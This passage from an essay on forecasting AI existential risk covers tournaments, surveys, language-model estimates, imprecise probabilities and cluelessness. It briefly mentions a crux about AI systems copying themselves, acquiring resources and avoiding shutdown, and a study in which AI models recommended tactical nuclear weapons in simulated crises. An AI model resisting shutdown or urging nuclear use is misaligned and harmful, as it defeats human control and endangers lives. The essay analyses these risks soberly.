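The test was too weak to show that skill is irrelevant. Karger had warned in 2024 that the most and least worried participants had given surprisingly similar short-range forecasts. If two people both expect little to happen by 2025, we cannot tell from the events of that year which of them is right about 2100. Karger compares this to telling a flat line from an exponential curve near its start. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and may separate people better. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The experts gave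 this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

A survey after the tournament gives an idea of how much the superforecasters' estimates of extinction would rise if they accepted that AI was advancing faster than they had thought. It asked participants to assume that AGI, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Among superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% without this assumption, and the median estimate of extinction from any cause was 1% with it. The corresponding figures for the experts were 2% and 6%. Both groups gave higher estimates under the assumption, but the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', so most of their disagreement must be about what would happen once such AI existed.

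The groups agreed more on what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different dangers. The superforecasters chose differently only when they imagined allocating $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks, and their final answers to that question put nuclear weapons first.

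### Asking for odds instead of percentages

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public online. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger's first reaction was to wonder whether he could have surveyed the public online instead of running the tournament.

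The researchers then asked the same people again in a different way. They gave examples of events with known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to fill in the number in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The researchers had not told the respondents anything about extinction.

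The experiment changed both the format of the answer and the list of examples, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. People who answer in percentages may think mainly of whole numbers between 1 and 99, and so give 1% or 2% for "very unlikely". The examples may also have anchored people to lower answers. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability on offer. They may have had no idea of the right number, or they may have wanted to say the risk was as small as the form allowed.

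The smaller figure is not obviously better. If the risk is the same every year, a 1 in 15 million chance over about 78 years amounts to one extinction in more than a billion years, from all causes together. Such confidence is hard to justify in a world with thousands of nuclear weapons. The experiment shows that many people have no stable estimate of the risk, only an impression that it is small.

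Giving people a known risk for comparison can also help. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. When Karger told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. But she knew something about how stings and lightning compare, and few people have similar knowledge about extinction.

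The experts' 3% may depend just as much on the format of the question. In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the other format on experts or superforecasters, and no such test seems to have been published since. One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. A sceptical reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new format made the superforecasters' estimate a thousand times lower and the experts' ten thousand times lower, their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI would be roughly 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000.

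### An adversarial collaboration

One explanation for the lack of agreement in 2022 was that participants had not engaged seriously with one another. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The participants it called "concerned", all experts in the subject, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. Those it called "skeptical", mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The institute asked them to find cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the long-run risk.

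According to Karger, the participants each spent between 50 and 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments well, but hardly changed their views. They also looked for questions whose answers might bring the groups closer together, but expected that learning the answer to the best one would close the gap by only about one percentage point.

One of the cruxes shows why the expected change was so small. It was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that the most advanced AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this finding would raise their estimate of the danger from about 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only a 1% chance of happening by 2030, so the upward change they expected was 1% of 0.9 percentage points, or less than 0.01 points. A crux can have a small expected effect even if it would change estimates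 greatly, because people who thought a decisive event likely would already have adjusted their estimates. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss such questions because their expected effect is low.

The two groups agreed more closely on other questions than on their headline estimates. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important areas by 2100. For a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. These outcomes included extinction, but also the loss of half the population together with a large fall in human wellbeing. Many sceptics apparently thought a disaster was quite possible but would come much later or fall short of extinction.

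This makes the dispute partly about timing. The choice of estimate also matters in practice. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines whether faster science is worth the dangerous technologies it may bring, and its results depend heavily on whether one uses the superforecasters' estimates or the experts'. Karger, who discusses the paper, advises against taking a midpoint between the two. If a conclusion holds with either 0.3% or 3%, it does not matter which group is right, and if it changes, people should be less sure of it.

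### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can reach many more specialists than a tournament can, but each specialist gives the questions much less thought. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. This was the third round of a survey that, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, began in 2016.

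Different respondents answered different versions of the survey's question about extinction. In the most general version, they estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5%. The median was also 5% when the question was limited to the next hundred years, and 10% when it specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

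The last result is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could lead to such an outcome, so the narrower question should not get the higher answer. Different people answered each version, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine, and the effect was as large as many disagreements between supposed camps. Specifying a period made no difference to the median, although it excludes every later disaster.

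None of these figures is directly comparable with the tournament's 3%, because the survey included disempowerment, which people could survive.

Answers to the general question also varied widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%, more than three times the median. Few readers would want to adopt the mean, because that would treat people who were certain of extinction, or certain that it could not happen, as no less likely to be right than the other respondents.

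Estimates from people who have thought less about the subject can change within an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The survey adapted the general question from Grace and colleagues but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

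The audience had chosen to come and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, so its high estimates are poor evidence about the risk. Still, these newcomers readily changed their estimates after a short talk and a discussion, while the tournament's participants, whose opinions were already settled, barely changed theirs in four months. Neither result shows that the final estimates were accurate.

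### Agreement among language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the general question, using the same wording as the survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' did, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, a fifth as large.

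The models' similar answers are weaker evidence than similar answers from 241 people who had each studied the question separately. Developers train the models on overlapping collections of text, which include published estimates of this risk, and then adjust them by similar methods. Kauk asked for short explanations, and 18% of the answers referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. He concludes that the figure is unlikely to be an independent judgement and probably reflects an average of what people have written.

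The general point can be put more exactly. Averaging many estimates improves accuracy because some are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Shared errors do not cancel. Suppose that *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size, and that the correlation between any two of the errors is *r*. For the purpose of averaging, they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With no correlation, 241 models would be worth 241 estimates. With a correlation of 0.1 they would be worth about ten, and with a correlation of 0.5 only about two. Adding thousands more models would make almost no difference, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*.

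Nobody can measure *r* here, since that would require knowing the true probability. The narrow range of answers doesn't help, because the models would agree just as closely if they had all absorbed the same mistaken figure. Kauk found that newer models varied less than older ones but did not give higher or lower estimates on average. This could easily be because their developers trained them on more of the same text.

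Human estimates have a milder form of the same problem. Some of the tournament's experts took their numbers from Ord's book, and many belonged to the same movement. The superforecasters regularly talk to one another. On short-range questions, the median forecast was still much more accurate than a typical individual's, so the participants' errors must have been at least partly independent. But on AI progress both groups erred in the same direction, and no method of averaging their forecasts could have removed that error.

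Two of Kauk's other results are harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical estimate rising from about 7% at the lowest prices to about 13% at the highest. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates but raised the upper end of their plausible range. More capable models might assess AI's abilities more accurately, or they might just reproduce different parts of what people have written. Kauk suggests testing this by keeping published estimates out of a model's training data. If models trained that way still gave about 10%, the figure would be harder to dismiss as a repetition of the surveys, although the models would still be trained on the same human arguments about AI.

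## Describing ignorance without a single probability

Well-informed people have given answers as far apart as 0.38%, 3% and 20% to similar questions about AI, so it may be a mistake to insist on one number. A single probability also does not show how much evidence supports it. Economists and philosophers have long argued that some kinds of ignorance need to be described differently, and there are now several formal methods for doing so.

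### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the best-known distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), using "risk" for cases where people can measure the probabilities of the possible outcomes and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. A firm that knows how often its ventures fail can treat the losses as a regular cost, much as an insurer does, even if it cannot predict which ones will fail. Knight thought competition would then remove any profit, so he used uncertainty to explain why profits persist. In his terms, an asteroid impact is a risk, while losing control of AI is an uncertainty.

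John Maynard Keynes similarly held that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about the price of copper in twenty years' time or the obsolescence of a new invention (quoted in Elga 2010, *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*). Milton Friedman, quoted by the economics website Mises Wire, rejected the distinction between uncertainties that can be given a probability and those that cannot, because we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to everything.

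The two sides may be talking about different things. Keynes denied that anyone could calculate a probability from the evidence, while Friedman described how people choose. Someone who turns down a bet at ten to one behaves as if she had a credence, whether or not she could justify it.

Risk analysts also distinguish randomness from lack of knowledge, calling the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Lohn 2026), illustrates the difference with a die. The result of a roll is random, even to someone who has examined the whole die. Someone who hasn't seen one of the faces also doesn't know what is on it, but she could find out by looking.

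Lohn thinks ignorance accounts for by far the larger part of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes. He cites a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That frequency was measured only in simulations, and nobody knows how far a government in a real crisis would defer to a machine.

### Ranges of probability

An imprecise credence is a person's degree of belief represented by a set or range of probabilities instead of one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion compatible with the evidence. The person counts as believing only what all the members agree on.

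Suppose someone's credence in a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people ranges from 0.01% to 10%, and a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first is a precaution that would reduce the probability *p* of the catastrophe by one ten-thousandth of its value. The second is a health programme that would certainly save 1,000 lives. The precaution saves

8,000,000,000 × *p* / 10,000 = 800,000*p*

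lives in expectation, which is 80 lives if *p* is 0.01% and 80,000 if it is 10%. The programmes are equally good if *p* is 0.125%. Committee members with lower credences prefer the health programme and those with higher ones prefer the precaution, so the range leaves the two unranked.

Leaving the two options unranked is different from judging them equally good. If they were equally good, saving one more life would make the health programme better, but a programme that saved 1,001 lives would still be unranked against the precaution. The range does settle easier choices. At every probability in it, the precaution is better than a programme that saved 50 lives and worse than one that saved 100,000.

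### Evidence that does not single out a number

Elga rejects imprecise credences but illustrates the case for them with an example. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There is no clear reason why anyone's credence that the next object will be toothpaste should be 54% rather than 18%. More time or a better computer would not help, because the evidence is too unspecific. Philosophers such as James Joyce and Isaac Levi conclude that a reasonable person with such evidence would not adopt a precise probability.

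A single number also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Many people would give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss both to a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and to a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed, but they know far more about the first. Keynes called the amount of evidence its weight, as distinct from which outcome it favors. If credences can be ranges, the first coin can have a credence of 50% and the second the whole range from 0 to 100%.

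Defenders of precise credences can reply that new evidence changes the two probabilities by different amounts. By Laplace's rule, seeing one head raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to 67% for the untested coin, but only from 50% to 50.5% for the tested coin. This is a good reply, but it does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the tested coin.

Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, which suggests they think red is more probable. But they also often prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more probable. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, so either these people are making a mistake or their attitude to the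 unknown proportion has to be described another way.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that precise credences also handle agnosticism badly. One of his arguments, as the Encyclopedia reports it, applies readily to rates of catastrophe. Suppose someone knows only that a kind of disaster happens on average once every 100 to 10,000 years. If she treats all the intervals in that range as equally likely, the middle value is 5,050 years, or about 0.02% a year. If she treats all the annual rates from 0.01% to 1% as equally likely, the middle value is about 0.5% a year, or once every 198 years. Both assumptions are natural ways to express the same ignorance, but their middle values differ by a factor of 25, and someone who keeps the whole range does not have to choose between them.

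Ranges can also follow from precise estimates. If one event has a 60% chance and another a 70% chance, the chance of both is 42% if they are independent. If nobody knows how they are related, the chance of both could be anything from 30% to 60%.

### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that no good rule tells people with imprecise credences how to act. He imagines someone who knows she will be offered two bets on rain, one straight after the other. On Bet A, she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. On Bet B, she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. If she accepts both, she is guaranteed to gain $5.

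If her credence in rain is *x*, the expected values of the bets in dollars are

A: 15 − 25*x*

B: 25*x* − 10.

Bet A is worth taking if *x* is below 60%, and Bet B if *x* is above 40%, so anyone with a precise credence will accept at least one. If someone's credence instead ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. It seems reasonable to say she may accept or refuse each bet, but then she may refuse both and give up the $5 that accepting both would guarantee.

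She could avoid this by always betting according to the middle of her range, 45%. But then she should pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. Elga argues that if her evidence is too unspecific to support a credence of 45%, it is also too unspecific to support that price. He also rejects a rule that anyone who has refused A must accept B, because for someone who cares only about money, the possible gains and losses from B are the same whether or not she was offered A.

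One reply is that she should look ahead. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through what happens if she always chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If she has accepted A, she will accept B, because accepting it guarantees her $5, while refusing it leaves her with a bet whose expected value may be −$5. If she has refused A, she will refuse B, because the expected value of B alone may be −$7.50. She can foresee that accepting A leads to a certain $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so she accepts both bets. Elga has acknowledged that this rule gives the right answer here.

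Mahtani doubts that the reply succeeds, because it assumes people can predict their own choices. In her view, people with imprecise credences typically decide such bets on a whim, and might accept a bet and then refuse the same one five minutes later. That seems true of many people, but it is less clear that it must be true of a government that has published a rule and intends to follow it.

Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about series of choices are too strong, and they defend some rules that permit refusing both bets. In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz develops a suggestion by Sarah Moss that people can keep an imprecise credence but accept a precise one when they have to act. The Encyclopedia adds that even if no good rule existed, this would show only that some decisions are hard, not that people should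 have precise beliefs.

The dispute matters less for the reliability of estimates than it might seem. Elga says that requiring a precise credence does not mean the evidence permits only one. Two people with the same evidence could give a catastrophe probabilities of 0.01% and 10%, and his argument would not show that either was irrational.

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, uses his conclusion to dismiss an argument for a form of cluelessness, the view that nobody has impartial grounds for preferring any act to another. Precise credences would let people rank the acts, but if the evidence permitted several credences, the ranking might depend on which one a person happened to have.

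### Learning from an imprecise credence

Imprecise credences can respond to evidence. Suppose a researcher's credence in a catastrophe ranges from 0.01% to 10%, and the researcher then makes a discovery that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the lower end rises to about 0.1% and the upper end to about 53%.

If her credence had ranged from 0 to 100%, the discovery would not have changed that range, because no evidence can move a credence of exactly 0 or 100%, and the values in between would still fill the rest. She could never learn anything about the danger. Peter Walley, a statistician who favours imprecise probabilities, accepts this as a consequence of complete ignorance, but points out that people who start out nearly ignorant can reach reasonable conclusions. A critic who says nobody can estimate the probability of extinction should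 therefore avoid claiming complete ignorance, which would make all future evidence useless.

More evidence can also widen a range. Suppose you have no idea whether a claim is true. Someone who knows writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, and then covers the heads and tails markings. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 50%. If the coin lands with the claim facing up, it has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads now ranges from 0 to 100%. The width of a range is therefore not a simple measure of how little someone knows. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories, so such losses may not count against imprecise credences in particular.

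### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes another pair of numbers, from a theory of evidence that Glenn Shafer published in 1976. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for a claim. "Plausibility" is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

Suppose you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one face definitely has one. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen faces could also have stars. If someone asked you for a single probability, you might answer 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen have stars.

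That answer assumes that the unseen faces resemble the seen ones. If you thought each unseen face had an even chance of having a star, you would answer 5/12. Belief and Plausibility require neither assumption.

Lohn writes such judgements as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates the probability as

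*C* / (*C* + *N*).

The same stated probability can then represent very different states of knowledge. Lohn uses the example of a 25% estimate, which he attributes to the people most concerned about AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration (Karger gives their estimate as 20%). If the estimate stands for [0.25, 0.75, 0], the experts know everything relevant and only chance remains, so Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. If it stands for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. The experts would then be like people who have seen only four faces of a thousand-sided die, one of which has a star.

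People who hear such a number may also mistake a credence for a frequency. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of a strategist who told CNBC there was a 50/50 chance that AI would destroy humanity by mid-century.

Lohn shows that two groups could agree about the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. Sceptics with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would say 0.1%, and concerned experts with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would say 25%. They would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they do not know. He thinks the actual participants probably disagreed about the evidence for it too, based on the reasons they gave, but nobody asked them for the three numbers.

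But his formula for the probability can mislead. An expert with slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it might have [0.001, 0, 0.999], which the formula would turn into a probability of 100%. A ratio of two tiny amounts of evidence is a poor guide to what to expect when ignorance is nearly total.

### Combining experts, and the limits Lohn admits

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The combined result depends on how we treat the remaining 85% and 80%, and on the rule for combining the experts' views. If the remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is the weight on which they conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief in catastrophe becomes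 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Lohn also considers an analyst who trusts each expert only 30% and treats the other 70% as ignorance.

| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
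| Certainty of no catastrophe, with 30% trust in each expert | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules are for combining the judgments of experts who have independent evidence. If two experts have read the same articles, Dempster's rule counts those articles twice. Logarithmic pooling, which works rather like averaging, is for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently.

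Lohn acknowledges that no rule for combining evidence is always best and that some produce paradoxes. In an example modelled on one by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert is 99% certain that a war will start in Asia, and another is 99% certain that it will start in Europe. Each assigns the remaining 1% to no war. Because that is the only outcome both experts consider possible, combining their views with Dempster's rule gives certainty that there will be no war.

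Lohn also admits that experts would still have to guess. Judging the strength of evidence may be no easier than estimating a probability, and analysts have had less practice at it. It might be easier in some cases, as when a jury can judge a witness's reliability better than the truth of her story. Nobody has tested which approach is more accurate for AI catastrophes. Lohn says his main reason for moving away from probability is to help people understand and communicate the danger better, rather than to improve accuracy. He suggests that policymakers ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against one.

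### Whether these methods make estimates more reliable

A range of probabilities is more likely than a single number to be compatible with the evidence, but partly because it is less specific. A range of 0 to 100%, for example, is never wrong, but it is uninformative. For extinction, a range is also as hard to test as a single number, because there are no comparable events to test it against.

The ends of a range need justification too. If the lower end in the earlier example were 0.005% instead of 0.01%, the precaution might save only 40 lives in expectation, so it would no longer be clearly better than a programme that saved 50. Choosing between 0.005% and 0.01% may be as arbitrary as choosing between 1% and 2%.

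Some limits come from evidence. Eighty years without nuclear war make an annual probability above 3.7% implausible, but they don't set a lower limit above zero. For AI, both ends of the range depend mostly on judgement, so a wide range is mainly a way to show the lack of a reliable estimate more accurately than a single figure would.

Reporting more accurately how much evidence supports an estimate can still lead to better estimates later, because it shows whether more evidence would help. An expert who answers 25% because she has seen four faces of a thousand-sided die should look at more faces, while one who has seen every face has nothing left to learn by looking and only has to decide what to do about a 25% chance.

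## The argument that only the present can be reliably affected

Someone could have a trustworthy estimate of the chance of a catastrophe and still doubt that anything people do now will reliably benefit the far future. Some philosophers have argued that the effects of an act shrink with time until they no longer matter. Others think the effects may be enormous but nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad. A donor can safely ignore distant effects if they are tiny, but it is much less clear that she can if they are enormous and unknown.

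### Ripples and future knowledge

G. E. Moore gave an early version of the first view in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He suggested that as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whatever one had done. The effects of a single act become "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area", and probably won't outweigh an obvious difference in the immediate results. J. J. C. Smart was more confident, writing in 1973 that we do not normally need to consider very remote consequences because they soon approach zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond".

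Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, and his argument does not depend on effects shrinking over time. He held that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, since we cannot know today what we will only discover tomorrow. He still accepted some social predictions, such as economists' predictions of what will happen under given conditions. His argument is a good reason to distrust a detailed forecast of the year 3000, but not to distrust every claim about the future. For example, we can know without predicting any discoveries that if everyone dies in 2050, people will discover nothing afterwards.

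### Effects that do not fade

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), rejects the comparison with ripples. Suppose you stop on the way home to help an old woman across the road. This slightly changes when each of you gets everywhere else that day, and you delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of them would have conceived a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who does different things and has different descendants. The number of people whose identity depends on your act grows with each generation.

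James Lenman had used effects of this kind in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) to argue against judging acts by their consequences. Many important acts, such as killing someone or having a child, affect who will later exist. The total consequences of those people's lives are likely to far exceed anything the agent could foresee. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, then people seldom have any idea which acts are right.

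The good and bad effects usually don't cancel out, even roughly. Suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit and 10,000 later effects, each of which independently adds or subtracts 1 unit with equal probability. The running total of these later effects is a random walk, so its typical size grows with the square root of the number of effects. Here the total averages about 80 units in one direction or the other, and the act has better consequences overall than doing nothing only about 50.4% of the time.

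Greaves accepts that we cannot know which act will turn out better, but argues that we can still choose sensibly by comparing expected value. Helping the old woman might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator, but so might walking past her, and every such story about helping has an exactly matching story about walking past. If the matching stories are equally likely, they add nothing to the difference in expected value between the two acts. In the numerical example, the act is still worth 1 unit in expectation, however large the later effects are.

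This answer relies on a principle of indifference, which says to give possibilities equal probabilities when you have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejected the principle because it can contradict itself. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, it seems to require a probability of one half that the book is red, since it either is or isn't. But if you list ten possible colours, it seems to require one tenth. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle needs limits. Medical researchers use a version of it when they begin an analysis without favouring any result, and a patient who rejected it altogether would have no grounds for trusting a test. Nobody has stated the right limits precisely, but equal probabilities seem clearly right when the stories about helping and not helping match exactly.

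### Complex cluelessness

Greaves calls such cases "simple" cluelessness and thinks they are harmless. She worries more about "complex" cluelessness, in which there are specific reasons to think one act would have better unforeseen consequences, specific reasons to think the other would, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators have fairly good evidence of how many children's deaths the nets prevent. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children of her own. Lower child mortality may also change how many children families choose to have. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population would be good, and these further effects could outweigh the benefit to the child.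 Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's concern that if foreign donors pay for health services, governments may feel less pressure to provide them.

The arguments for and against a larger population are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not apply, and the lack of a conclusive argument does not give each side a 50% chance of being right. Greaves explores the idea that people in this situation should have imprecise credences, which are ranges of probabilities rather than single values. On one rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, which would permit both giving to the charity and keeping the money. She is not satisfied with this rule because it makes the choice look like one between two equally good options, when people wondering whether a large donation might do harm seem to face a harder problem.

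However, she points out that complex cluelessness is common. People choosing a career or deciding whether to have children, and governments deciding whether to go to war, will find good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people make such decisions without being paralysed. This may mean that donors to charity should be less troubled by cluelessness, or that people should be more troubled by it when they make these other decisions.

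*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes. If so, her answer to Lenman would fail even for small acts. If the distinction holds, it still gives little support to concentrating on the present, because her best example of complex cluelessness is one of the most popular present-focused charities.

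### Three washout arguments

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that we cannot justifiably expect anything we do now to have a positive and more than negligible influence on events a billion or more years away. He gives three arguments, any one of which would be enough if it succeeded.

The infinite argument starts from a premise about physics. On a straightforward reading of current theory, the universe will last forever, and random fluctuations will occasionally produce new galaxies. If you raise your hand, you move particles that move other particles, and given endless time these changes will affect what happens in galaxies that do not yet exist. Nearly every act would then have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones. The second premise is that an expected-value calculation has to include all of them unless it discounts the future.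 If a gift to charity has an immediate value of *m*, and burning down a neighbour's house has an immediate value of *n*, their total values are

*m* + ∞ − ∞ and *n* + ∞ − ∞.

Neither value is defined, so they cannot be compared. Doubting the physics does not solve the problem, because even for someone who gives this account of the universe only a 0.1% chance, the gift is worth 0.999*m* + 0.001(∞ − ∞), which is still undefined.

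This is a serious difficulty for anyone who counts every effect of an action, but it doesn't support acting for the present, because such a person can't rank distributing malaria nets above committing arson either. Longtermists could stop counting at some point after the last stars burn out, on the grounds that nobody knows anything about what happens later. Schwitzgebel thinks this would be reasonable, but adds that anyone who ignores one period because of ignorance should be willing to consider an earlier cut-off.

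The second argument, from cluelessness, supports an earlier one. It can be set out as follows.

1. We should act for the sake of the future beyond a billion years only if we can justifiably think that some available act is more likely to improve it than to make it worse.
2. The leading candidate is preventing human extinction.
3. There are equally plausible stories in which early extinction, or a disaster close to it, would be better for that future.
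4. We have no good way to judge between these stories.
5. We should therefore give that future no weight in our decisions.

Schwitzgebel tells two such stories to support the third premise, without endorsing either. In the first, humanity is almost certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years and would badly damage the planet in the process. A planet with people and other thriving species is worth *X* a year, a healthy planet without people is worth *X*/100, and a damaged one without people is worth *X*/200. If people stay until they destroy themselves, the total over a billion years is about 5 million *X*. If they peacefully stop having children now, dolphins and other animals thrive and the total is 10 million *X*.

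The result depends on the assumption that humanity is doomed. On the same figures, if people had even about a 0.5% chance of flourishing for the whole billion years, it would be better for them to stay. Schwitzgebel replies that if people left, a wiser and more peaceful species, perhaps descended from dolphins or bonobos, might also evolve.

In the other story, humanity learns from a nuclear war to be careful. Suppose the war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but the survivors reduce the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% a century for the next 10,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13.3%, without the war and 0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰, or 14.0%, with it. The advantage disappears if the survivors reduce the risk only to 1.95%. Nobody could know which figure was right, and Schwitzgebel argues that inventing numbers for this story is just as easy as inventing them for the more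 familiar one.

He needs to show that speculation about these outcomes should carry no weight at all, not just that the good and bad ones are almost equally likely. If the chances were 50.1% and 49.9%, the small difference multiplied by trillions of lives could still decide what to do. He suggests several ways to justify giving such speculation no weight, including treating the good and bad possibilities as exactly balanced, or accepting that decision theory is more likely to mislead than to help here.

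The third argument grants, for the sake of discussion, that we know which acts tend to be good for the very distant future.

1. An act now can benefit people a billion years away only if an unbroken chain of causes connects it to them.
2. The chain has many chances to break, because later people may undo the act's effects or make it redundant.
3. These chances multiply, so the probability that the chain lasts a billion years is extremely small.
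4. Even an enormous benefit, multiplied by so small a probability, is negligible.

If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, its chance of lasting ten million centuries is one in a number with about three million digits. No plausible number of future people could make up for that. Schwitzgebel also considers a much more favourable case, in which humanity, if it survives the next 10,000 years, has a 1% chance of almost eliminating existential risk and permanently adopting good values. The chain would then have only a 1% chance of breaking every million years. On these assumptions, its chance of lasting a billion years is 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 2.3 million.

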